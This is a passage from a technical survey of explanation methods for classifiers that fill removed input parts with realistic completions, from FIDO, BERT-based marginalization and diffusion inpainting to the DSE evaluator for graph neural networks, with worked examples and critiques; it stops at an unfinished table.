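The spread of the outputs is also informative. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) used a language model to draw 100 replacements for each word of a sentence. Their classifier correctly labelled the film review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. With "cold" in place of "forced", the probability of a negative review stayed near 1, but with "beautiful" it fell to 0.00014. An average hides this variation, so Harbecke and Alt also report the standard deviation, which measures how sensitive the classifier is to that position in the sentence and does not depend on the original word. The five outputs for the nitro group can be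 read the same way. One of them is 0.62, so some surroundings weaken the prediction considerably, which the mean of 0.84 does not show.

### FIDO

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) write in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that Zintgraf and colleagues had already averaged predictions over alternative pixel values in 2017, one image patch at a time. Chang and colleagues instead filled the gaps with an inpainting network, a neural network trained to fill holes in photographs with plausible content. They also searched for the best region directly instead of testing patches one after another. They call the method FIDO because it fills in the region that a form of dropout removes.

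FIDO can search for either of two regions, following a pair of definitions by Dabkowski and Gal. One is the smallest region whose replacement destroys the prediction, and the other is the smallest region that preserves the prediction when everything else is replaced. Let $z$ be a mask with $z_u=1$ if pixel $u$ stays and 0 if the inpainter replaces it, $\phi(x,z)$ the filled-in image, and $s$ the log-odds of the class. The two losses are

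$$L_{\text{destroy}}=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[s(\phi(x,z))+\lambda\lVert 1-z\rVert_1\big],\qquad L_{\text{preserve}}=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-s(\phi(x,z))+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

The first objective penalises the number of replaced pixels, and the second penalises the number of kept pixels. (The paper prints these penalties in reverse, which does not fit its definition of the mask.) The two objectives correspond to fidelity plus and fidelity minus, except that they replace the masked part of the input with a completion instead of deleting it.

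Each pixel has a probability $\theta_u$ of being kept, which starts at 0.5. At every step, FIDO draws a batch of masks, has the inpainter fill in the removed pixels, runs the classifier on the results and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. Since a yes-or-no draw has no gradient, FIDO uses the same kind of low-temperature soft draw as PGExplainer. The final probabilities form the explanation. One image takes 300 batches and about a minute on one graphics processor. Results were poor with fewer than four masks per batch, which Chang and colleagues attributed to noisy gradients.

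The "destroy" objective produced more artefacts, which are highlighted specks unrelated to the object. The classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, and Chang and colleagues suspect that it is easy to find a few pixels that raise the probability of any of the other 999. Raising the probability of one particular class is harder, so they used the "preserve" objective for their main experiments.

The results depend heavily on the measure used. One measure crops the image to the highlighted region and enlarges the crop, and the score is lower, which is better, when the region is small and the classifier still recognises it. FIDO scored −0.021, the best earlier method scored 0.076, and FIDO with grey or blurred fills scored above 0.7. But when the task was to draw a box around the object, FIDO failed on 57.0% of images, while a fixed box in the middle of the picture failed on only 46.9%. Chang and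 colleagues reply that a classifier may need only a small part of the object, or something beside it, such as the net around a fish. This is possible, but it also means that the box test cannot confirm the explanations.

In a third test, Chang and colleagues replaced pixels in order of importance and counted how many it took to lower the class score. FIDO needed the fewest, but the test filled the gaps with the same inpainter that FIDO had used during its search. They acknowledge that this may have favored FIDO, but point out that versions of FIDO with two other context-based fills also beat the versions with heuristic fills, even though the test used neither of those context-based fills.

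They also tried adding the inpainter to an older method that learns fractional masks. An inpainter needs a mask that marks each pixel as either missing or present, so they first had to round the fractional mask at some threshold. The resulting maps changed greatly with the threshold, and the box error ranged from 57.5% to 90.2%, compared with 52.1% for FIDO on the same 1,000 images. A graph explainer with a soft edge mask has the same problem.

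### Inpainting in existing explainers

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) tests whether realistic fills help methods other than FIDO, changing only the fill in three explainers. The first slides a grey patch across the image and records how far the class probability drops. The second, LIME, greys out random sets of segments and fits a simple model to the outputs. The third, which the paper calls MP2, grows a blurred region until the classifier no longer recognises the object. The table gives the results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the original fill first and the inpainted one second. Lower values are better throughout.

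| | Error in locating the object | Class probability as top pixels are zeroed | Score of the cropped region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% → 39.0% | 0.200 → 0.177 | 0.377 → 0.312 |
| LIME | 28.1% → 26.6% | 0.136 → 0.117 | 0.119 → 0.116 |
| MP2 | 24.4% → 24.0% | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.089 → 0.054 |

Every change is an improvement, though most are small. For locating objects, simplifying the third explainer, MP2, mattered much more than inpainting, since the older method it is based on had an error of 29.4%. The middle column is the best evidence for inpainting, because that test sets pixels to zero, which should favour the explainers that grey pixels out.

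The intermediate outputs help to explain the gains. When the sliding patch lay entirely outside the object, grey patches changed the class probability by 0.09 on average and inpainted patches by 0.04. For LIME, the classifier assigned about 20.5% of the greyed-out images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). Similarly, the GNN of Wu and colleagues labelled many kinds of fragments "cycle". With inpainted images, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes, and LIME's explanations varied less between random seeds.

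Agarwal and Nguyen also criticise FIDO's preference for the "preserve" objective. Both papers used the same inpainter, which had learned to fill holes in a scene. It painted a believable background when only the bird was missing from a photograph, but when it was given only the bird, it produced backgrounds containing stray feathers and beaks. Redrawing a nitro group inside an intact molecule is like the first task, and scoring a nitro group by itself is like the second. The second task is more common, since most explainers search for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction, but it gives the generator less context.

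### Shapley values and the data manifold

Tabular data allow a cleaner test, because researchers can sometimes work out the correct conditional distribution. Frye and colleagues applied the estimator to Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in $v$ when the feature joins those already present, over all orders in which the features could join:

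$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. Suppose the nitro group and the ring are the only two features, and $v$ is 0.40 with neither, 0.84 with the nitro group, 0.50 with the ring and 0.92 with both. The nitro group raises $v$ by 0.44 if it is added first and by 0.42 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.43. The ring's is 0.09, and the two values sum to 0.52, the full rise from 0.40 to 0.92.

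Standard software computes $v$ with the marginal average. Frye and colleagues call this "off-manifold", because the spliced inputs lie away from the thin region (the manifold) that real data occupy. In one of their tests, each data point had 20 features that were noisy readings of a single hidden value of 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation must give those five features the highest scores. With the marginal average, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while errors were far rarer with the conditional average. The marginal average fails here because splicing two ordinary points with different hidden values creates a point whose features disagree, and the model learned to flag such points as outliers.

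The conditional average in that test came from the known formula for the data. For data without such a formula, Frye and colleagues propose two estimators.

The generative one builds on a variational auto-encoder, the kind of model that the VGAE adapts to graphs. Alongside the usual encoder $q(z\mid x)$ and decoder $p(x\mid z)$, it trains a second encoder $r(z\mid x_S)$ that receives only the kept features. Training maximises

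$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The second term trains the new encoder to infer from part of the input what the first encoder infers from the whole input. To complete an input, the model draws $z$ from $r$ and decodes it. The evaluator then averages the outputs over many draws.

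The supervised estimator trains a substitute model $g$, which receives the kept features and a marker for the missing ones, to minimise the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $g(x_S)$. Many inputs share the same kept part but have different outputs, and the single prediction that minimises the squared error over them is their mean, which is 0.84 for the five outputs in the nitro example. With enough data, $g(x_S)$ therefore approaches the conditional average without generating any completions.

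For a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, Frye and colleagues could also compute the conditional average directly by sampling respondents who gave the same answers on the kept features. They compared the estimators by mean squared error, which cannot reach zero because the kept features do not determine the output.

| | Marginal average | Generative | Supervised | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
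| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

On the survey data, the generative estimator removed about half of the marginal average's avoidable error, and the supervised estimator removed nearly all of it. The supervised estimator also needed roughly a tenth as many runs of the original model for the same precision. However, it needs a new substitute for each model, whereas one generator serves all models trained on the same data. It also produces no completions to inspect.

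The conditional average can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores, a consequence some researchers reject. Frye and colleagues altered an income classifier so that it ignored a person's sex but still made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal Shapley value for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional one changed little, because other features reveal a person's sex. Researchers disagree about whether such a score describes the model or only the data.

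### Masked language models

For text, Google's language model BERT provides a ready-made conditional distribution. It learned by guessing hidden words from their context, so it gives a probability for every word that could fill a gap. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) used these probabilities as weights to average a classifier's predictions. In its example, a classifier rated the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Blanking out the second comma lowered this to 0.890, which made the comma seem to contribute to the positive rating. Replacing the comma with "a" gave 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gave 0.457, but BERT assigned "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affected the average.

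BERT's vocabulary has only 30,522 entries (words and pieces of words), so the average can be computed over all of them without sampling. Kim and colleagues included only entries with a likelihood above 0.00001, about 791 per position, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full sum. The choice of language model affected the scores far more. Further training BERT on film reviews reduced the importance of "film" in one review from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, with the same classifier.

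Kim and colleagues reported that their method beat replacement by a blank, but Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, traced that result to the test. Kim and colleagues had scored explanations by replacing the most important words with BERT's suggestions. Pham and colleagues repeated this test and added one that deleted the words instead. On the film reviews, the BERT method scored 0.492 in the first test (lower is better), against 0.507 for plain deletion of one word at a time. In the second test, it scored 0.473 against 0.424. Each method did better under the test that removed words in its own way. In tests that avoided this bias, such as retraining the classifier without the highlighted words, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that the BERT method was better than deletion.

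They give two reasons. Deleting a single word hardly disturbs a classifier, costing between 1 and 5 percentage points of accuracy on their three datasets, so there was little for realistic fills to repair. The other reason is a flaw in the average itself. If the language model restores the original word with probability $p$, and $\bar f$ is the mean output for all other words, the importance of the word is

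$$f(x)-\big[p\,f(x)+(1-p)\,\bar f\,\big]=(1-p)\big(f(x)-\bar f\,\big)$$

When "hot" is masked in "hot air balloons", BERT assigns it a probability of 0.9997. The importance of "hot" can then be at most 0.0003, however much the classifier relies on it. Pham and colleagues use log-odds, and their score shrinks towards zero in the same way. It stayed near zero even when they randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer. The same would happen on a graph if nearly every molecule with a certain scaffold carried a nitro group, because a good generator would keep restoring the group and removing it would seem to have no effect.

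Realistic fills helped more when much of the text was missing. LIME deletes about half the words, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling those gaps with BERT improved LIME's explanations slightly but consistently in the retraining tests, though the explanations agreed no better with the words that people had marked as important. Scoring a small explanation subgraph by itself removes even more of the input than LIME does, so LIME is the more relevant of the two cases for graphs.

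### Diffusion inpainting

More recent studies of images use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step and can follow a written prompt. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) use one such model, Stable Diffusion, to test finished explanations. They mask the most important 10% to 50% of an image, in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then prompt the model with the name of the classifier's second-choice class and have it fill the gap. The explanation scores only if the classifier then switches to that class. The score is lower if the evidence for the new class lies outside both the repainted area and the areas that already supported that class.

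This differs from the conditional average because the prompt steers every completion towards one rival class. It measures whether repainting the highlighted region is enough to turn the image into something else. The repainted area is limited to 50% of the image because, with more to repaint, Stable Diffusion often just added an object of the rival class, so the prediction switched whether or not the explanation had found the right region. The test also works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which were 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for two of the classifiers.

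For three convolutional networks, the new test separated real explanations from random ones better than tests that delete, blur or average pixels. For a vision transformer, it did about as well as the best of these. SmoothGrad, an explainer whose maps are scattered across the image, ranked first in the older tests, but explainers with compact maps ranked higher in the new one. Cohen and colleagues attribute SmoothGrad's earlier success to unnatural inputs, though a test that works in patches may itself put scattered maps at a disadvantage.

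In a user study, 22 people gave 656 judgements on pairs of maps from cases where the new test and an older one ranked different explainers higher. They strongly preferred the maps from the explainer ranked higher by the new test. But they were judging which map best fitted the image and its predicted class, and if a classifier relied on the background, a faithful map would look wrong to them.

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bases each explanation on a single completion. It examines a model that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. Stable Diffusion painted ice or water over the seals in 44 images, and the detections vanished in 36 of them. The mean confidence fell from 0.696 to 0.108. The paper describes 0.108 as the mean for the eight images that still had detections,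 but the detector's threshold was 0.40, so it must be the mean over all 44, with zeros for the other 36. The remaining detections would then have a mean confidence of about 0.59, close to the original 0.696.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also tried to replace the seals with boats. Only 20 attempts produced a believable boat, and the detector labelled half of those boats as seals. In a third experiment, they pasted the original seals onto 15 new kinds of background, from beaches to offices. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 composites, but in some scenes it labelled clouds or studio equipment as seals. These backgrounds are closer to marginal than to conditional draws, since Stable Diffusion generated them without reference to the seal.

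All edits used one fixed random seed, so a standard error cannot be calculated for any single image. The variation could be large. In one case, two fills looked similar, but one led to no detection and the other to a detection with 0.45 confidence. Removing the seals took about 4.5 seconds per image. At that rate, the 170 completions in the earlier example would take nearly 13 minutes per explanation.

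### Why graphs are harder

A graph generator must either include or omit each edge, whereas an image generator can make a pixel slightly too dark and still produce a believable photograph. Harbecke and Alt make the same point about text, where no valid input lies between one word and another, and conclude that explanations should use only inputs that could occur. Gradients do not pass through yes-or-no decisions about edges, so an explainer that learns from completions needs a workaround, such as a soft approximation, which brings back fractional edges.

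There are also too many possible completions for a full sum like the one for text. With the nitro group's three atoms kept and six others to connect, 33 pairs of atoms could each share a bond or not. That gives $2^{33}$, or about 8.6 billion, sets of bonds, before the generator chooses any elements. Direct matching, which worked for the drug survey, is an option for a nitro group because many molecules in the mutagenicity data contain one, but for an explanation with ten or fifteen bonds, the only match may be the original molecule.

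The evaluator must also decide how many atoms each completion should have. A hole in a photograph has a fixed number of pixels in known places, but the gap around a nitro group could hold six atoms or thirty. If every completion has the same number of atoms as the original, the completions retain information about the complement that the evaluator meant to remove. If the number varies, that alone may change the GNN's output, particularly when its readout sums over atoms.

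The phrase "given $S$" needs a definition. In an image, it means that certain pixels have certain values. Atoms have no fixed positions, so in a graph it has to mean something like "the molecule contains a nitro group". The evaluator must decide whether to count molecules with two nitro groups, which satisfy this condition twice. Another decision is whether a completion may add bonds between the kept atoms, because a list of edges to keep does not specify whether the missing ones should stay missing.

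Molecules also have to obey valence rules, which limit how many bonds an atom can form; a carbon atom, for example, can have at most four neighbours. If a generator decides separately on ten possible bonds for a carbon, each with a probability of 0.3, the atom ends up with more than four neighbours about 15% of the time, and a single such atom makes the whole molecule invalid. Discarding invalid graphs solves this but requires extra draws, and the molecules that remain can still be unlike any the GNN saw in training.

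## A generator conditioned on the explanation subgraph

In 2022 Wu and colleagues built a graph generator to fill this gap. Their method, Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation (DSE), keeps the edges of an explanation subgraph, draws other edges from a modified VGAE, and averages the GNN's output over the resulting completions. It can score finished explanations from any explainer. Wu and colleagues derive the average from a causal argument, but this argument doesn't change the calculation, so the usefulness of DSE depends almost entirely on the generator.

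### The causal diagram

The argument starts from a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Its four variables are the input graph $G$, the explanation subgraph $S$, the GNN's prediction $Y$ and the distribution shift $D$. An arrow runs from $G$ to $S$ because the explanation is a piece of the graph. The arrow from $S$ to $Y$ represents the effect an evaluator wants to measure. The other two arrows run from $D$ to $S$ and from $D$ to $Y$.

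Those last two arrows form a second route between the subgraph and the prediction, $S \leftarrow D \rightarrow Y$, which causal theorists call a back-door path. $S$ and $Y$ could be correlated through $D$ even if the subgraph had no effect on the prediction. On this account, a removal-based score mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the shift.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe $D$, which is rather abstract, as a combination of the GNN's training data, its trained weights and the explainer. The training data determine the weights, the weights influence which edges the explainer selects, and the GNN uses the same weights to make a prediction from the selected subgraph.

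For a single trained GNN, however, the data and the weights are constant, so they cannot be confounders, which create misleading correlations by varying from case to case. The GNN that labelled so many TR3 fragments "cycle" was extrapolating poorly to inputs unlike its training graphs. This error would occur even if the fragments were picked at random, without an explainer.

### The front-door formula

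$D$ cannot be measured, so an evaluator cannot remove its influence by comparing only cases with the same $D$. Wu and colleagues instead use Judea Pearl's front-door adjustment, which works with a hidden confounder if the cause affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable that the confounder does not influence directly.

The textbook example is smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, where a hidden gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In DSE, the completion $C$ takes the place of the tar. The new diagram has the arrows $S \rightarrow C \rightarrow Y$, while $D$ still points to $S$ and $Y$ but not to $C$.

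The derivation needs a notation for interventions. $P(Y\mid do(S=s))$ is the distribution of the prediction when somebody sets the subgraph to $s$, as opposed to observing cases in which it happens to be $s$. Because $S$ affects $Y$ only through the completion, the effect splits into two links:

$$P(Y\mid do(S=s))=\sum_c P(C=c\mid do(S=s))\;P(Y\mid do(C=c))$$

The first link is easy. Only $S$ points to $C$, so setting the subgraph and observing it have the same consequences for the completion:

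$$P(C=c\mid do(S=s))=P(C=c\mid S=s)$$

The second link still has a back-door path, $C\leftarrow S\leftarrow D\rightarrow Y$. Holding the subgraph fixed blocks that path, so the formula averages over all subgraphs $s'$, each weighted by how common it is:

$$P(Y\mid do(C=c))=\sum_{s'}P(Y\mid C=c,S=s')\,P(S=s')$$

Putting the pieces together gives the DSE score:

$$P(Y\mid do(S=s))=\sum_c P(C=c\mid S=s)\sum_{s'}P(Y\mid C=c,S=s')\,P(S=s')$$

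Here $s$ is the explanation under evaluation, and $s'$ serves only for the averaging in the inner sum.

Some invented numbers for the smoking example show the inner sum at work. Half of all people smoke, and 90% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Their cancer rates are:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar | 16% | 10% | 13% |
| No tar | 12% | 6% | 9% |

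15.6% of smokers and 6.4% of non-smokers get cancer, a difference of 9.2 percentage points. Using the averages in the last column, the front-door formula gives a cancer rate of $0.9\times13+0.1\times9=12.6\%$ if everyone smoked and $0.1\times13+0.9\times9=9.4\%$ if nobody did. So smoking causes 3.2 of the 9.2 points, and the gene accounts for the rest. The adjustment changes the answer because smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar have different cancer rates.

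### Why the adjustment cancels

Nothing like this difference exists in a trained GNN. The network receives the completed graph and nothing else, and its weights are fixed, so a given completion always produces the same output, whichever subgraph the evaluator started from. In symbols, $P(Y=y\mid C=c,S=s')=f(c)_y$ for every $s'$. The inner sum is then

$$\sum_{s'}f(c)_y\,P(S=s')=f(c)_y\sum_{s'}P(S=s')=f(c)_y$$

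and the whole formula becomes

$$\sum_c P(C=c\mid S=s)\,f(c)_y=\mathbb E\big[f(C)_y\mid S=s\big]$$

Researchers had already used this conditional average for images, tables and text. The nitro group that sits on either a ring or a chain scores 0.88 with or without the adjustment.

Wu and colleagues argue in a second appendix that the adjustment does matter, and that FIDO, the image method that fills gaps with an inpainting network, gives a biased estimate without it. They rewrite the inner part of both formulas as sums over $s'$:

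$$\text{FIDO: }\sum_{s'}P(Y,s'\mid c)\qquad\qquad \text{DSE: }\sum_{s'}P(Y,s'\mid c)\,\frac{P(s')}{P(s'\mid c)}$$

FIDO lacks the fraction, which gives less weight to subgraphs that a particular completion makes more likely. But if the prediction is a fixed function of the completion, then $P(Y=y,s'\mid c)=f(c)_y\,P(s'\mid c)$. The fraction cancels the last factor, and both sums equal $f(c)_y$. The appendix does not consider this case, although it is the one that applies to an ordinary GNN. (As printed, the first line of the appendix's formula for DSE is identical to its formula for FIDO, presumably because a "do" is missing.)

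The fraction is also undefined for most subgraphs. A completion contains the subgraph it grew from, so a nitro group on a ring could never have grown from a chlorine on a chain. For such an $s'$, $P(s'\mid c)$ is zero. This violates the front-door adjustment's assumption that every combination of cause and intermediate can occur. Skipping the undefined terms would distort the score. If the subgraphs that could have led to a completion made up 30% of the total, the inner sum would fall from 0.92 to 0.28, even though the GNN's confidence had not changed.

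In practice, DSE seems to avoid this. The caption to the paper's diagram of the generator describes the DSE score as the average probability that the GNN assigns to the target class over the completions. This plain average is reasonable to compute and needs no causal diagram to justify it, but it requires a generator whose completions follow the true distribution given the explanation.

The same formula can measure what happens when the explanation is taken away. For this, Wu and colleagues subtract the score of the complement from the score of the full graph:

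$$P(Y\mid do(S=G))-P(Y\mid do(S=G\setminus s))$$

The first term is the GNN's original output, and the second averages over replacements for the explanation. This amounts to fidelity plus with completions. The paper's experiments all concern explanations on their own, so they do not show whether the generator would put a missing motif back, as BERT did with "hot" in "hot air balloons".

### The conditional VGAE

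The generator is a conditional variational graph auto-encoder (CVGAE). Unlike in an ordinary VGAE, the encoder runs twice, once on the full graph and once on the subgraph, and each node's random vector has one half from each run:

$$z_i\sim\mathcal N\Big(\big[\mu_i(G),\,\mu_i(S)\big],\;\mathrm{diag}\big[\sigma_i^2(G),\,\sigma_i^2(S)\big]\Big),\qquad p(A_{ij}=1\mid z_i,z_j)=f_A\big([z_i,z_j]\big)$$

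The encoder has three layers of a GNN originally designed for crystals. The decoder $f_A$ is a small two-layer neural network that takes the two vectors concatenated, and it can learn patterns that the inner product of Kipf and Welling cannot express. For example, the two oxygens of a nitro group have the same surroundings, so their mean vectors are identical. The inner product of a vector with itself is never negative, so the inner-product decoder would give a bond between them a probability of at least 0.5. $f_A$ can learn that such oxygens do not bond to each other.

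Each round of training starts with 256 real graphs. The training program hides a random share of their edges, passes the full and the broken graphs to the encoder, and draws the missing edges from the decoder's probabilities. A second network, the discriminator, then learns to tell the completed graphs from the real ones. The program repeats these steps with new graphs and updates the generator. The overall objective is

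$$\min_{\text{generator}}\;\Big(\mathcal L_{\text{VAE}}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{C}+\omega\max_{\text{discriminator}}\mathcal L_{D}\Big)$$

The first loss is the usual one for a VGAE, except that the decoder only has to recover the complement $\bar S$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{VAE}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log p(\bar S\mid Z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z\mid G,S)\,\|\,p(Z)\big)$$

The second is a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of graphs from the same class. With $z_G$ for the combined vector of a graph and $B_+$ and $B_-$ for the other graphs of the same class and of different classes,

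$$\mathcal L_C=-\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{\sum_{G'\in B_+}\exp(z_G^\top z_{G'}/\tau)}{\sum_{G''\in B_+\cup B_-}\exp(z_G^\top z_{G''}/\tau)}\right]$$

Suppose there is one graph of each kind and $\tau$ is 0.1, the value used in the paper. If the inner product is 0.5 with the graph of the same class and 0.3 with the other, the fraction is $e^5/(e^5+e^3)=0.88$ and the loss is 0.13. If both inner products are equal, the loss is 0.69.

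The third loss comes from the Wasserstein generative adversarial network, a scheme for training a generator against a discriminator. The discriminator's score $d$ should be high for real graphs and low for completions:

$$\mathcal L_D=\mathbb E\Big[d(G,y)-d(C,y)-\lambda\big(\lVert\nabla_C\,d(C,y)\rVert_2-1\big)^2\Big]$$

The discriminator is trained to widen the gap between the first two terms, and the generator is trained to close it. The last term penalises the discriminator if its score changes too steeply or too gently as the completion changes, which makes training more stable. The discriminator also receives the graph's true label $y$, so the generator does best when its completions look like real graphs of that class.

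The generator had to fill in a smaller share of each graph's edges in training than in evaluation. The paper lists a masking ratio of 0.3 for TR3 and 0.6 for the other datasets, without making clear whether this is the share of edges hidden or kept. On either reading, training hid fewer edges than evaluation, where the explanations contained only 15% of a graph's edges on TR3 and 20% elsewhere, leaving 85% and 80% to fill in. Training also hid edges at random, whereas an explainer may return a compact motif.

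### What the encoder sees during evaluation

Completions used for evaluation should depend only on the explanation. During training, however, the encoder also receives the entire graph. Wu and colleagues say they sample completions from the decoder for evaluation, but neither this description nor the pseudocode in the appendix specifies the encoder's input.

The encoder presumably receives both the full graph and the subgraph, as in training, since the paper defines no other encoder. If it received only the subgraph, half of every node's vector would lack its usual source. Frye and colleagues trained a second encoder for partial inputs, but DSE has neither such an encoder nor a loss that would train one. Drawing the vectors from the standard Gaussian would not work either, because the decoder receives information about the explanation only through those vectors.

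If the encoder does receive the full graph, evidence can leak from the complement into the completion. Suppose an explainer wrongly returns two ring bonds for the nitro molecule. The node vectors can still encode the nitrogen bonded to two oxygens, and the decoder can put those bonds back. The GNN's output then stays close to its original 0.92, and a useless explanation gets a high score. The reconstruction loss rewards this. The KL term limits how much information the vectors can hold, but its weight $\beta$ is only 0.0001. The leak would also invalidate the second step of the front-door derivation, because $G$ would influence the completion directly, not only through $S$.

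The results on TR3 and MNIST superpixels rule out wholesale copying, though a partial leak remains possible. If the generator reproduced every complement, all explanations would score about as well as full graphs, which scored above 0.95 on both datasets. Under DSE, the explainers' average scores were 0.39 to 0.43 on TR3 and 0.11 to 0.12 on MNIST superpixels. On the third dataset, Graph-SST2, every explainer scored between 0.95 and 0.97, so even complete copying is hard to exclude.

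Class labels can also introduce evidence into the completed graph, because both the contrastive loss and the discriminator push the generator towards content typical of a class. Even a generator that sees only the explanation could add such content. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, Fang, Liu and colleagues illustrate this objection with chlorine atoms in mutagenic molecules.

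### No new nodes

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their generator can only add edges between nodes of the explanation subgraph. They define those nodes as the endpoints of the explanation's edges. A nitro group therefore has three atoms, and only its two oxygens are not already bonded to each other. DSE could produce two completions, with or without a bond between the oxygens, and neither would include the carbon ring or chain that the group is attached to. A five-node house has six of ten possible edges, so DSE could produce 16 completions, none of which would include the tree that the house is attached to.

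The encoder's equations suggest a less restrictive reading, because they assign a vector to every node of the full graph. A completion may therefore keep all the original nodes and redraw only the edges. The nitro group could then be attached to a ring, but only one made from the original six carbon atoms.

Keeping the nodes also leaks information. Each graph in Graph-SST2 is a film review, and each node is a word or part of a word, with a BERT vector that represents its meaning. If the completions keep every node, the GNN still receives every word of the review, whichever edges the generator draws. An explanation that selected "the" and "of" could then score well because "dreadful" was still in the graph.

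The paper also acknowledges that some completed reviews are ungrammatical and attributes this to the limited training data. Edges in these graphs represent relations between words, and the generator learns only the relations that occur in the training reviews.

### Ranking six explainers

To test the scores, Wu and colleagues applied GNNExplainer and five other explainers to TR3, MNIST superpixels and Graph-SST2, with a different type of GNN for each dataset. Of the other five, SA and Grad-CAM use gradients, and CXPlain measures how much worse the prediction gets when a feature is left out. PGM-Explainer perturbs the graph and fits a probabilistic model to the results. Causal Screening adds edges one at a time, choosing each by its effect given the edges already chosen.

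For the first two datasets, the reference ranking was based on precision, the share of an explanation's edges that belong to the known motif or digit. Graph-SST2 has no ground truth, so 70 volunteers each answered ten questions drawn from a pool of 32 reviews, choosing the explanation or explanations that best accounted for the sentiment. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the reference ranking and the ranking by each score.

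| | TR3 | MNIST superpixels | Graph-SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal-based score | 0.011 | −0.142 | 0.657 |
| DSE | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.714 |
| Range of the six DSE scores | 38.6–43.2% | 10.8–12.3% | 95.2–96.4% |
| Score expected by chance | 33.3% | 10% | 50% |

The removal-based scores failed on the first two datasets. On TR3, they did not separate the explainers, because the GNN classified almost any fragment as a cycle. On MNIST superpixels, they ranked PGM-Explainer second, although only 2% of its edges belonged to the digit. They ranked GNNExplainer fourth, although it had the highest precision, at 58%. DSE ranked GNNExplainer first and PGM-Explainer last.

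With six explainers, a correlation of 0.943 means that the two rankings differ only by swapping two adjacent explainers. Six of the 720 possible rankings are at least that close to the reference, so a random ranking would be that close less than 1% of the time. The evidence for Graph-SST2 is much weaker, because about 7% of random rankings would reach its correlation of 0.714 and the removal-based score was nearly as good.

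The narrow range of the scores is a bigger worry. On MNIST superpixels, all six lie within 2.3 percentage points of chance. SA beats Causal Screening by 0.02 points, and CXPlain beats PGM-Explainer by 0.01. If both orderings were reversed, the correlation would fall from 0.943 to 0.771. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and rerunning the random generator could easily reverse differences this small. Fang and colleagues later found much weaker agreement on the same dataset with a partly different set of explainers.

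For individual explanations, the improvement was smaller still. Wu and colleagues also correlated the precision of each explainer's explanations with their scores. With removal, most of these correlations were negative, so more precise explanations tended to score worse. The most notable gain from DSE was for GNNExplainer on MNIST superpixels, where the correlation rose from −0.11 to 0.17. Some correlations remained slightly negative, which they attribute to the limits of their generator.

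The two results are compatible. Averaging over many graphs cancels much of the noise in individual scores, so DSE can rank explainers correctly even though its score for any one explanation is unreliable. A developer could make some use of DSE to choose between explainers, but a chemist could not use it to decide whether to trust the explanation for one molecule.

The paper's case studies look better than these averages. In the three TR3 examples where the removal-based score stayed at 100% or 0%, the DSE score rose as the explanation included more of the motif's edges. In the negative film review, averaging over 50 completions raised the explanation's score from 0.385 to 0.913.

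That rise is too large to be due to chance in the 50 draws. Outputs between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.913 have a standard deviation of at most 0.28, so the standard error of the mean is at most 0.04. But the higher score is right only if the completions did not bring back other negative content from the review. Completing an uninformative subgraph of the same review would have helped check this. If that also scored about 0.9, little of the high score would be due to the explanation.

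### Comparing four generators

Wu and colleagues compared the CVGAE with a random generator, an ordinary VGAE and ARGVA, a VGAE that uses adversarial training to keep its node vectors close to the Gaussian. They used two measures. Validity is the increase in the score of the ground-truth subgraph once the generator has completed it. The other measure, which the paper calls fidelity, has nothing to do with fidelity plus or minus and is easier to think of as prediction error. It takes random subgraphs and compares the GNN's output on the full graph with its average output on the completions:

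$$\mathbb E\sum_y\Big(f(G)_y-\mathbb E\big[f(C)_y\mid S\big]\Big)^2$$

This formula uses a sum over classes where the paper writes an average, because some of the paper's values exceed 1 and an average of squared differences in probability cannot. Validity should be high and prediction error low.

| | TR3: validity | TR3: error | MNIST: validity | MNIST: error | SST2: validity | SST2: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
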